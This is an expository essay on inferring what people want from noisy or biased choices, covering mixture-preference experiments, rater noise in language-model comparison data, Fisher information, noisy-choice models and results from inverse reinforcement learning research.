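If people vary their answers because they want a mixture, they should take the mixture when someone offers it. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this with 900 people. In the first part, participants used a slider to combine two gambles in any proportion, such as 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B. In the second, they used the slider again to choose between one of the original gambles, say A, and the mixture they had made. Someone who wanted the mixture should now move the slider all or nearly all the way to the mixture. Someone who preferred A, and whose first setting reflected that preference with some noise, should lean toward A again.

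One group knew that their own mixtures would return. Another had no slider and gave ten separate answers to each question, which Adeney converted into a mixture. About half of the slider answers, and a third of the sets of ten, were mixed. The table covers those cases:

| | Slider | Slider, forewarned | Ten answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned the same way again | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 60–69% |
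| Took their own mixture | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18% |
| Neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 25–32% |

(Some answers fit both of the first two descriptions, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.)

Adeney concludes that noise around a steady preference is the main explanation. The results are evidence against a widespread wish for mixtures, but the 75.7 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random slider settings would have passed the same test at least 60 percent of the time. The forewarned group also chose their own mixtures more often than chance, so some people in the other groups may have wanted their mixtures but not recognized them.

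Variation that looks like noise may be deliberate. Someone who answers the same question ten times in a row and splits 7 to 3 probably didn't make three mistakes, and may be showing how strongly they lean toward one option. This would reconcile the two experiments, since people could split their answers on purpose, as Agranov and Ortoleva found, without valuing the mixture more than their favorite option.

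### Indifference and unsettled preferences

A person who likes two options equally has no reason to choose the same one every time. But one can explain away any inconsistency this way. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every reversal as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that exact indifference should be rare and should occur where two gambles have nearly equal value. In their data, the difference in value did little to predict who would vary. Some people also paid for a coin toss to choose between the gambles, which is further evidence against indifference, because someone who is truly indifferent has no reason to pay.

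Dohmen and Gerasimou tested indifference more directly, by asking whether a ranking that allowed ties could explain all 75 of a person's choices. Such a ranking could explain the choices of about a quarter of people, and around half of those people's rankings included at least one tie. So indifference could fully explain the reversals of roughly one person in eight, but it leaves most reversals unexplained.

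People may also not yet know what they prefer. Both recent experiments let them avoid answering. In Adeney's slider version, people skipped 8.7 percent of the first-part questions and accepted a random mixture instead. If they had no preference between A and B, they should have struggled to choose between A and a blend of the two, but they answered 76 percent of those follow-up questions. Dohmen and Gerasimou let people postpone a choice for a small fee, and few did, mostly when no gamble stood out. These rates probably understate how often people are unsure, because many would rather give an uncertain answer than none. People also became more consistent with practice, which suggests that some preferences form during the experiment.

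### What a 70–30 split means for a machine

Suppose a machine has observed someone choose A seven times out of ten and B the other three, and must now choose for them. If the person prefers A and chose B by mistake, the machine should always choose A. If they want variety or a hedge, it should choose both in the same proportions as they did.

Suppose a person chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and A is worth 5 to them and B is worth 2. If they choose B only by mistake, always choosing A for them gives them 5, while copying their choices gives them 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 on average, which is 0.9 less.

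Suppose instead that the person is hedging. They have two ways of valuing the options and judge each choice by whichever gives the lower value. A is worth 8 and B is worth 2 under the first, and A is worth 5 and B is worth 9 under the second. Taken alone, A still counts as 5 and B as 2. If the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, a mixture of 70% A and 30% B is worth 6.2 under both valuations. Always choosing A is now worth 1.2 less than the mixture.

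With these numbers, the machine should always choose A if it estimates more than a 57 percent chance that slips are the explanation. Adeney recommends giving people the option they choose most often, which seems a reasonable default when nothing suggests the person values variety. If the person is indifferent, the machine can choose whichever option is cheaper. If the person's preference is unsettled, the machine would do better to wait or to make the choice easy to undo.

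The order of a person's choices can help show whether they are mixing deliberately or their judgments are noisy. Adamo and Coricelli point out that someone aiming for a mixture tends to compensate, following several As with a B. Sanborn and colleagues find that noise in people's judgments tends to carry over from one judgment to the next, which would produce runs of the same answer. Frequent alternation would therefore suggest deliberate mixing, but a machine would need to observe the same choice many times to confirm this, and everyday choices seldom repeat exactly.

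### People who rate language models' answers

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. When two raters disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a choice they would reverse the next day. More ratings would average out these reversals, but not differences in what the raters want.

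Repeating questions to the same rater separates the two. Let *r* be the rate at which a rater reverses on a repeated pair, and let *d* be the share of pairs on which two raters really do favor different answers. If both raters are equally consistent and their errors are independent, they will disagree at the rate

D = r + d(1 − 2r)

Suppose two raters disagree on 30 percent of pairs and each reverses on 20 percent of repeats. Then *d*, the share of pairs on which their values differ, is (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 percent. A developer who looked only at the 30 percent would think their values differed almost twice as often as they do. Under the same assumptions, a rater picks their own favored answer about 89 percent of the time, and taking the majority of three independent attempts would raise that to about 96 percent.

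The gamble experiments are a poor guide to the real value of *r*. Judging two long answers means weighing accuracy, tone, completeness and other qualities, and the work on tilted patterns suggests that noise builds up as people combine more evidence. But a rater may also remember a distinctive answer and repeat their earlier choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Developers can measure *r* by showing some pairs to the same rater again after a few days. Swapping the order of the answers in half of those pairs would reveal whether the rater tends to pick whichever comes first.

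Raters may also deliberately split their choices when two answers are nearly tied, much as people split their ten choices between gambles. A scale that lets raters record how strongly they prefer one answer would capture these near-ties directly, so fewer of their reversals would look like mistakes.

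## How much can one noisy action reveal about what a person wants?

A machine can learn something about a person's ideal from a single setting on the dial, and something about a rater's values from the rater's choice between two answers. Statisticians measure how much with *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely an observation lets them estimate an unknown number. Noise usually lowers Fisher information, but in some situations a person who occasionally makes mistakes reveals more about what they want than a person who never does.

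### Fisher information on the dial

If the machine observes someone set the dial to 53, it can calculate how probable that setting would have been for each possible ideal θ. The more steeply this probability falls off on either side of the best-fitting θ, the narrower the range of ideals that remain plausible.

Fisher information is the average curvature of the logarithm of this probability. For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

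log-probability of setting a = constant − (a − θ)²/(2σ²)

Differentiating twice with respect to θ gives −1/σ². Reversing the sign gives the information in one setting:

I = 1/σ²

With σ = 2 this is 0.25, and someone twice as steady would supply four times as much.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, set out two standard properties of this measure. Information from independent observations adds up, so *n* settings carry n/σ². And according to the *Cramér-Rao bound*, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of the information:

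variance ≥ σ²/n

The average of *n* settings has exactly this variance, so a cleverer unbiased method could not extract more precision from the same settings.

An estimate is "unbiased" here if it is right on average whatever θ is. The person's actions may still be biased, so on the misleading dial the bound applies to estimating 53, not the true ideal of 50.

A biased estimate can have a smaller error than the bound. A machine that always guesses 50 has no variance, and it does well with people whose ideal is near 50. More usefully, if ideals are known to vary between people around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, a machine can pull its first estimate of each person's ideal slightly toward 50. This cuts the typical error from 2 to about 1.86. After a hundred observed settings, the advantage is almost gone.

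### Formulas for noisy choices

To find the information in a choice, the machine needs a *noisy-choice model*, a formula for the probability of each choice in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, proposed an early one in the 1920s. In its simplest version, a person perceives the value of each option with some error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. The errors follow a bell curve, have the same size for every option, and are independent of one another. If A is worth u_A and B is worth u_B, then

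P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B)/(σ√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) uses this kind of noise for software that helps people weigh conflicting goals. It treats the true values as something users can't access directly, even though their comparisons depend on them.

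The Bradley-Terry model, which developers often use to turn comparisons of language models' answers into scores, has a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The Boltzmann model extends this to any number of options and adds a *rationality parameter*, β:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × value of a)

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. In the gamble experiments, people gave their usual answer about 86 percent of the time. With two options, that rate corresponds to a value of about 1.8 for β times the difference in value between them.

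*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes the Boltzmann model as the most popular model of random choice in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring someone's objective from a sequence of their actions. In this setting, an action's value includes its later consequences. Researchers usually write the objective as a *reward* to maximize, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

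Economists use the same formula. It follows from adding an independent error to each option's value, as Thurstone did, but drawing the errors from the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this connection to apply the same statistical methods in both fields.

The assumed distribution of errors matters for easy choices but hardly at all for difficult ones. Suppose Thurstone's formula and the Bradley-Terry formula both predict that a person picks the worse option one time in four when the options' values differ by a certain amount. When the difference is five times as large, Thurstone's formula predicts a mistake about once in 2,700 choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts one in 244. A system that observes a single such mistake would therefore revise its estimate of the person's values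 much more under Thurstone's formula.

All three models also assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value, so choosing between two complicated gambles is no noisier than choosing between two simple ones with the same difference in value. Researchers can also disagree about what the noise is added to. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers noise in a gamble's expected utility and noise in its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed payment a person would find equally attractive. An assumption that looks reasonable for one, such as a symmetric spread of preferences across a population, can be less plausible for the other.

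Choices alone may not settle which assumption is right. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that nobody can observe the distribution of the noise directly, and describes an earlier analysis by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) in which the assumption about noise changed which account of people's preferences the data supported. When the noise was assumed to have the same size for every choice, the data favored alternatives to expected utility theory. When its size was allowed to vary, the alternatives did no better than expected utility.

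### When mistakes carry information

Now suppose that the machine controls the dial. It sets the level to *t*, and the person says whether that is too high. They answer "too high" with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(t − θ)))

so they are right more often when *t* is further from their ideal. Assume for now that the machine knows β.

Karabag and colleagues give the information that a yes-or-no answer carries about *p* itself, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The machine wants to know about θ, so it also matters how quickly *p* changes as θ changes. That rate is βp(1 − p), ignoring the sign. Squaring it and multiplying by the information about *p* gives

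I = β²p(1 − p)

When *t* is exactly at the ideal, *p* is one half and the information is β²/4. More noise means a lower β, so noise always hurts here. The table compares this with a question asked 4 units away from the ideal:

| β | Information at the ideal | Correct answers 4 units away | Information 4 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.0024 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 92% | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.0013 |

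When *t* is four units above their ideal, the person with moderate noise is about 11 times as informative as the very noisy one and 20 times as informative as the most reliable one. The most reliable person says "too high" practically every time, and would say the same if *t* were 6 or 10 units above their ideal. Their answers show which side of *t* the ideal is on, but very little about how far away it is. The person with moderate noise is wrong about one time in twelve. They would be wrong more often if *t* were closer to their ideal, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates the distance.

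The most informative β at a distance *d* is about 2.4/d, which is 0.6 when *d* is 4. At that β, the person answers correctly about 92 percent of the time, whatever the distance. A more reliable person makes too few mistakes for the machine to learn much, and a less reliable person's answers depend too little on where the ideal is.

To reach a typical error of 1 unit from questions 4 units away, the Cramér-Rao bound requires at least 37 answers from the person with moderate noise and at least 746 from the most reliable person. Even 746 is optimistic, because the most reliable person has a nearly four in five chance of making no mistakes in that many answers. Without mistakes, the machine could infer that the ideal was well below *t*, but not how far below.

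This holds only if the machine asks at the same poorly chosen level every time. If it could change *t*, a person who always answered correctly would be the best one to ask. The machine could start at 50 and halve the remaining range with each answer, locating the ideal to within one unit after seven answers.

Even a well-placed yes-or-no question reveals less than watching the person set the dial, if both responses are equally noisy. Suppose the person answers by comparing *t* with a sense of their ideal that is as noisy as their own settings, with σ = 2. When *t* is exactly at the ideal, the answer carries 2/(πσ²), or 0.16, which is 64 percent of the information in a setting. But people may be less precise when they have to produce a number. If that raised the σ of their settings by more than about 25 percent, a well-placed question would be more informative. *When is it Better to Compare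 than to Score?* (2014) reports that numerical scores were often much noisier than comparisons in experiments on a variety of tasks. Estimates based on comparisons were more accurate than those based on scores when the noise in the comparisons was low enough.

### Can irrational people be easier to learn from?

Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. A person repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth θ and the other worth nothing, where θ is a positive whole number. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, whatever the value of θ, so the machine learns nothing about θ from watching them. A Boltzmann person takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. If the machine knew β and this probability exactly, it could work out θ exactly, however many possible values there were.

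However, the proof is about the person's whole *policy*, meaning the probabilities of all their possible actions, and a machine sees only individual actions. Suppose that β is 1 and θ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Identifying θ takes two bits of information, and a single action supplies about 0.07 bits. In a hundred actions, the person takes the worthless one about five times if θ is 3 and about twice if θ is 4, and those counts would often overlap by chance. One noisy action therefore reveals a little about θ, while a rational one reveals nothing, but the machine may still need hundreds of noisy actions to identify θ.

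Other kinds of irrationality can also make it easier to infer what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic, too short-sighted or too confident in their control over events, among other flaws. They used simulations because researchers can't assign a real person a particular irrationality or know for certain what that person wants. In 20 small, randomly generated environments, an algorithm that was given the correct model of the person tried to infer which of 64 objectives they had. With enough data, every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person.

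In a driving simulation, a machine had to infer which of four weights a driver put on maintaining speed while trying to merge between two slower cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so their actions revealed less than 1 percent of the information needed to identify it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half, because they sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they put enough weight on speed.

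These short-sighted drivers were informative because their behavior changed with the strength of their preference, whereas the far-sighted drivers behaved alike. The short-sighted drivers did not act randomly, but noise in choices can have the same effect, because it makes the frequency of each action depend on how much better that action is. Noise unrelated to the objective, such as a hand tremor, only makes the person's actions harder for the machine to interpret.

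The benefit also depends on what the machine needs to do. If it only has to choose between the same two actions on the person's behalf, the rational person's behavior is enough, since the first action is best for every θ. The size of θ matters when the options change, for example when the first action becomes risky and the machine has to judge whether it is still worthwhile. The machine also needs an accurate model of the person's errors. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model could lead the machine to worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behavior.

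### Watching someone who is still learning

People who are still learning what they like make choices they later stop making. If someone new to the dial tries 70, how soon they change that setting may be a good guide to how much they disliked it.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies this question with a *multi-armed bandit*, a set of slot machines with different average payouts that the player doesn't know. The player tries the machines and gradually settles on the best one. An observer sees which machine the player uses each time, but not what it pays, and has to estimate the average payouts. Once the player has settled, the observer learns nothing more about how much worse the other machines are.

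Suppose the player follows a standard strategy called *successive elimination*. They play every remaining machine once per round and drop a machine when its average payout falls behind the leader's by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks as the averages become more reliable:

margin after t rounds = 2√(2 log T/t)

where *T* is the total number of plays. An observer who knows the strategy can calculate the margin at the moment when the player drops a machine, and the machine's average payout must have been about that far behind. With 10,000 plays in total and payouts between 0 and 1, a machine that the player drops after 1,000 rounds is about 0.27 worse than the best, and one that lasts 4,000 rounds is about 0.14 worse.

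Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every strategy. If a player uses one of the worse machines *m* times on average, an observer's typical error in estimating its payout can't always be smaller than

(1/16) × 1/√m

Even someone who saw every payout would need many plays to estimate a machine's average payout, and someone who sees only the player's choices can't do better. Estimators designed for two common families of strategy come close to this limit. A player who explores more therefore gives the observer more to learn from, but loses more money by playing bad machines.

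Exploration helps the observer only if the player adjusts it in response to what they find. If someone tries machines at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one, the observer learns which machine won, but learns nothing about the payouts from the earlier choices. The observer must also know the player's strategy in some detail. Guo and colleagues show that a simple formula based on how often the player used each machine does not converge on the right answer, even with unlimited plays. An observer could realistically know the strategy if the player is software running a standard algorithm. People follow no published rule when they explore, so an observer would first have to find out how they do it.

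### Lower bounds for inverse reinforcement learning

A *lower bound* on data is a number of observations below which no method can succeed on every problem of a given kind. Several papers prove such bounds for inverse reinforcement learning, but these limits do not come from human variability.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a world with *n* states, such as positions on a map, and two actions in each. They construct a large set of problems that produce similar observations but need different rewards. A method that can't tell these problems apart must get some of them wrong. The number of observations required grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, slightly faster than the number of states. Because the constant is small, their formula gives a minimum of about 47 observed steps for 100 states.

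However, they assume that the machine already knows the best action in every state and has to learn from observation where each action leads. The bound would be the same if the person never made a mistake, so it measures the difficulty of learning about the world.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the machine for more. Many rewards can explain the same behavior, and the machine has to find all of them. If there are *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, and the machine wants an accuracy of ε with a failure rate of at most δ, the number of observations has to be at least proportional to

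(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Halving the permitted error thus takes four times the data. But here too the main result assumes that the machine is told how the person acts and that the person acts optimally, so the data is again needed to learn what actions lead to.

In an extension, the machine also has to learn what the person does. This takes surprisingly few extra observations, and their number doesn't depend on ε. Because the person is assumed to always act optimally, the machine needs to see each action only once to know that it's optimal. If the person takes an action at least 10 percent of the time in some state, 44 observations of that state are enough to see it with 99 percent probability. This shortcut would be dangerous with a real person, because the machine would take a single mistake as proof that the action was optimal.

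Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how accurately a machine can infer the reward of a person who chooses noisily. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the machine estimates the weights from *n* complete sequences of actions. They show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when actions have predictable consequences and the person follows the noisy-choice model.

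This is the same rate as σ²/n on the dial. The error measure weights each feature's error by how strongly that feature affects the person's behavior, and in the predictable case this weighting is the Fisher information multiplied by a constant. The estimate can therefore give any weight to a feature that never influences what the person does without adding to the measured error. For the other features, noise determines how many observations the machine needs, but it doesn't stop the estimate from converging on the right weights.

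### Choices do not show how much someone cares

In the Boltzmann model, β and the values of the options always appear multiplied together. If someone picks A over B 80 percent of the time, the machine can calculate that

β × (u_A − u_B) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

The same choice probabilities would result if A were worth 1.39 more than B to a person with a β of 1, or 13.9 more to a person with a β of 0.1. Watching the person choose among other options doesn't help, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. The data contain no Fisher information about the overall scale of the values, so the Cramér-Rao bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate of it is infinite.

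The theoretical results avoid this problem by assuming that the noise level is known. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behavior. Each is the log-probability of an action times the noise level λ (which is 1/β), plus a term that has no effect on behavior. For example, a bonus for being in a place changes nothing if moving there always carries an equal penalty. Doubling λ doubles the first part, so the scale of the reward is only as accurate as the assumed λ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also fix the noise level in advance.

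The dial is easier in one respect, because distances on it have known units. If the machine asks at several levels, it can estimate the ideal as the level where the person is equally likely to say "too high" or "too low", and estimate β from how quickly the answers change around that level. If it asks at only one level, it can't separate β from the distance to the ideal. Someone who answers correctly 92 percent of the time could have an ideal 4 units from that level and a β of 0.6, or an ideal 8 units away and a β of 0.3. The machine can use a person's mistakes to judge distance only if β is known or it asks at several levels. Even β and the ideal together don't show how much the person minds being a unit away from the ideal.

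For a machine that serves one person, the missing scale often makes no difference, because multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change which option is best. It matters when the machine has to compare people. Suppose two people share a thermostat. When each is alone, one chooses the warmer of two settings 80 percent of the time, and the other chooses the cooler one 95 percent of the time. If both had the same β, the second person's preference would be about twice as strong. But the second person may just be more consistent, and a machine that set the temperature from their choices could favor whoever makes fewer mistakes.

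## Which errors remain however many actions are observed?

A machine can often serve someone well without knowing how strong their preferences are. Errors about which option is best are more serious, and watching the person for longer does not always remove them.

### An offset that lasts a whole session

An offset that lasts a whole session resists averaging in the same way as slow drift in a person's movements. Suppose that a person's sense of the right level on the dial depends partly on how well they slept, which shifts all of a day's settings up or down by the same amount. If this offset accounts for a variance of 1 out of the dial's total of 4, the machine's typical error after *n* settings in one session is

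error = √(1 + 3/n)

A hundred settings leave an error of about 1.01, so they reduce the error slightly less than four independent settings would. Even an endless session would leave an error of 1.

The machine can't detect the offset from the session alone. The settings scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of about 1.73, so the σ/√n rule would give an error of 0.17 after a hundred settings, about a sixth of the true error.

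As with drift, the machine does better if it spreads its readings out:

| How the machine collects 100 settings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One session of 100 | 1.01 |
| Four sessions of 25 | 0.53 |
| Ten sessions of 10 | 0.36 |
| A hundred sessions of one | 0.20 |

These figures depend on the offsets averaging zero across days and on the ideal staying the same. If the ideal drifted, the older sessions would be misleading.

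### When a bias looks like a preference

On the misleading dial, the person settles around 53 in every session, although their ideal is 50. Their settings depend only on the sum of the ideal and the bias, so an ideal of 50 with a bias of 3 fits the settings as well as an ideal of 53 with no bias, or an ideal of 60 with a bias of −7. These combinations all assign the same probability to any given setting, so they cannot be told apart however many settings are observed.

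Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this problem to behavior in general. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. They suppose that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data cannot be the cause of the problem.

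Even then, the behavior is compatible with any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces the actions the person takes. Without some assumption about the planner, the machine can't limit the damage by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, the person might have a reward for which the machine's shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player called Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and calls his bet. She might want money, and have inferred from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she might be attracted to Bob and want him to win, and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call, so we would need to know how she reached the decision to tell them apart. Evidence about that process,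 such as how long she took, might therefore help even when more actions of the same kind would not.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce them. By this measure, some absurd accounts of a person do very well:

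- The person wants nothing, and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always fails.

If a program produces a planner and reward that fit a person's behavior, a little extra code can apply the planner to the reward and produce the behavior. So no account that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each absurd account adds only a few lines to a program for the behavior, which makes it about as simple as any fitting account can be.

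The correct account also has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner. Suppose that someone wants a warm house and is fairly good at getting one. In the reversed account, the person wants a cold house and fails to get one just as reliably. Both accounts predict the same actions, and their programs differ by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of human behavior is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for something, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This is weak evidence, because any accurate description of human behavior is long, and a detailed account could still be the shortest one that fits. A stronger argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account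 were as simple as any other, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable behavior, and which they did not get from observation alone. If a few obvious assumptions were enough to infer what people want, the impossibility result would have little practical importance.

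A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, objected that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against the mirror image. The reader thought a modest number of such examples would remove most of the harmful candidates. Armstrong agreed that obvious constraints rule out many rewards, but argued that a huge number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough constraints to exclude them all would amount to writing out the person's preferences by hand. Neither produced a complete set of assumptions to test, so the disagreement is partly about how much work remains.

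In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make only modest assumptions and learn the rest. They simulated people moving around a grid toward rewards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption doesn't exclude the mirror image, because someone could fail in the same way every time. So the researchers also either assumed that the person was close to optimal or included some tasks in which they told the machine what the person wanted.

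When the person's goals in some tasks were known, the machine first trained a neural network to reproduce the person's planning, then used that network to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the other version, it learned the planning and the rewards together. Learning a bias could be better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so imprecisely that it lost far more accuracy than it gained by learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person worked better. A more accurate network might reduce that loss, but it would still need the assumptions.

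Known goals would solve the problem on the misleading dial too. Suppose the machine asks the person to reproduce a level of 40 that they have just felt, and they settle around 43. It can then subtract 3 from their settings in ordinary use. If it averages a hundred independent settings from each task, its typical error is

√(4/100 + 4/100) ≈ 0.28

This is slightly worse than the 0.2 it would achieve with an unbiased person, but the estimate now converges on 50. The correction works only if the person makes the same error when matching a level as when choosing one.

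### Effort or a mistaken expectation?

People often stop short of a target when they reach, throw or push. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* that this habit can have very different causes. Their model describes a person who sees a target imperfectly, combines what they see with an expectation about where targets usually are, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Finding that action is slow for many cost functions, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. Given about 60 of a person's actions, the method can estimate their expectations and costs in seconds.

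In one version, the person dislikes effort as well as error. If the target is at distance *s* and the person reaches a distance *r*, the cost is

w(s − r)² + (1 − w)r²

For a person with perfect vision and steady muscles, the best response is r = ws, so someone with w = 0.9 would stop 10 percent short. But someone who doesn't mind effort at all might also stop short because they expect targets to be closer than they are.

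When vision is imperfect, the model makes the person's aim proportional to

w × μᵏ

where μ is the distance they typically expect and *k*, between 0 and 1, is how heavily they rely on that expectation. In one of the simulations, w is 0.9, μ is 1.5 and *k* is 0.5 when the target is hard to see. A person who doesn't mind effort (w = 1) but expects targets at about 1.2 would have exactly the same aim. As long as visibility stays the same, an unlimited number of reaches could not tell these two people apart.

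Changing the target's visibility separates the two causes. When the target is clearer, *k* falls to 0.2 because the person relies less on their expectation. The person who was mistaken then reaches about 6.5 percent further than the one who is saving effort. In simulations, Straub and colleagues found that 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility identified both causes more precisely than 90 trials at one level. This also assumes that the person's expectations and dislike of effort stay the same when the visibility changes, which can't be confirmed from the reaches alone.

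The ambiguity also appears in real data. Straub and colleagues analyzed a participant who had to produce forces of set sizes, and different assumptions about the cost led to very different conclusions about what that participant expected. An assistive machine would need to distinguish effort-saving from mistaken expectations, because someone saving effort might welcome extra power, while someone with a mistaken expectation would benefit more from a clearer view of the target.

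### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behavior will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a small error in the model affects the inferred objective. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as on the dial, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the model and the machine can still infer their objective with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

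In their example, the machine observes one action and assumes the usual noisy-choice model. The person follows that model too, except that if they had a particular extreme objective, they would be vastly more likely to choose an action in a tiny range around the observed one. Because the range is so small, the model remains almost exactly right about their behavior overall. But the observed action is overwhelming evidence for the extreme objective, and the machine's model doesn't account for this. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in exactly the range that contains the observed action.

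Hong and colleagues then prove a more reassuring result for people whose behavior changes smoothly with their objective. Roughly, as an outcome becomes more valuable, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. In that case, the average squared error in the inferred objective is at most

(2/c) × D

Here *D* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* reflects how sharply actions distinguish between objectives.

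On the misleading dial, the machine wrongly assumes a bias of zero. *D* is then b²/(2σ²), which is 9/8, and *c* is 1/σ², or 0.25. The bound is therefore 9, which allows an error of 3, the gap between 53 and 50. If the bias were only 0.3, the bound would allow an error of 0.3, so a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. The bound does not depend on the number of settings, so reducing this error requires a better model.

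The smoothness condition fails in some simple navigation tasks. The theorem also assumes that the correct model would identify a single objective, so it does not address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

To test the idea with real behavior, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine had to infer where the landing pad was. As its model of the players shifted from near-perfect play toward how they really played, its error fell steadily, with no sudden failures. However, the test represented real behavior with a model trained to imitate all 10 people together, so it could not show how individual differences would affect the result.

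### People who act in order to teach

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may choose actions that make their wishes clear. Suppose a person can walk to a building across the grass or along the pavement. If walking on the grass is fine and they only want to arrive, they are equally likely to take either route. If they also want to teach the machine that grass is fine, they will always walk on it.

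Suppose the machine starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to one, and the machine will be wrong whenever someone who isn't teaching happens to choose the pavement even though grass is allowed.

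Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that it is safer for a machine to take people's actions at face value than to assume they are teaching it, because failing to recognize teaching is never worse than seeing it where none was intended. When people aren't teaching, no machine does better than one that takes their actions at face value. People who teach choose their actions to help such a machine, so it does at least as well with them as with people who don't.

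They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid. Each of three tile colors could be safe or lose them points, so there were eight possible objectives. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path. As expected, the machine that assumed people were teaching did worse than the plain machine with people who were not teaching. But it did no better than the plain machine with people who were trying to teach.

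People teach in different ways, which explains part of the shortfall. The model of teaching fit only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the plain model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the machine that looked for lessons fell to 90 percent, while the plain machine was hardly affected. The rest of the shortfall must come from other ways people depart from the model.

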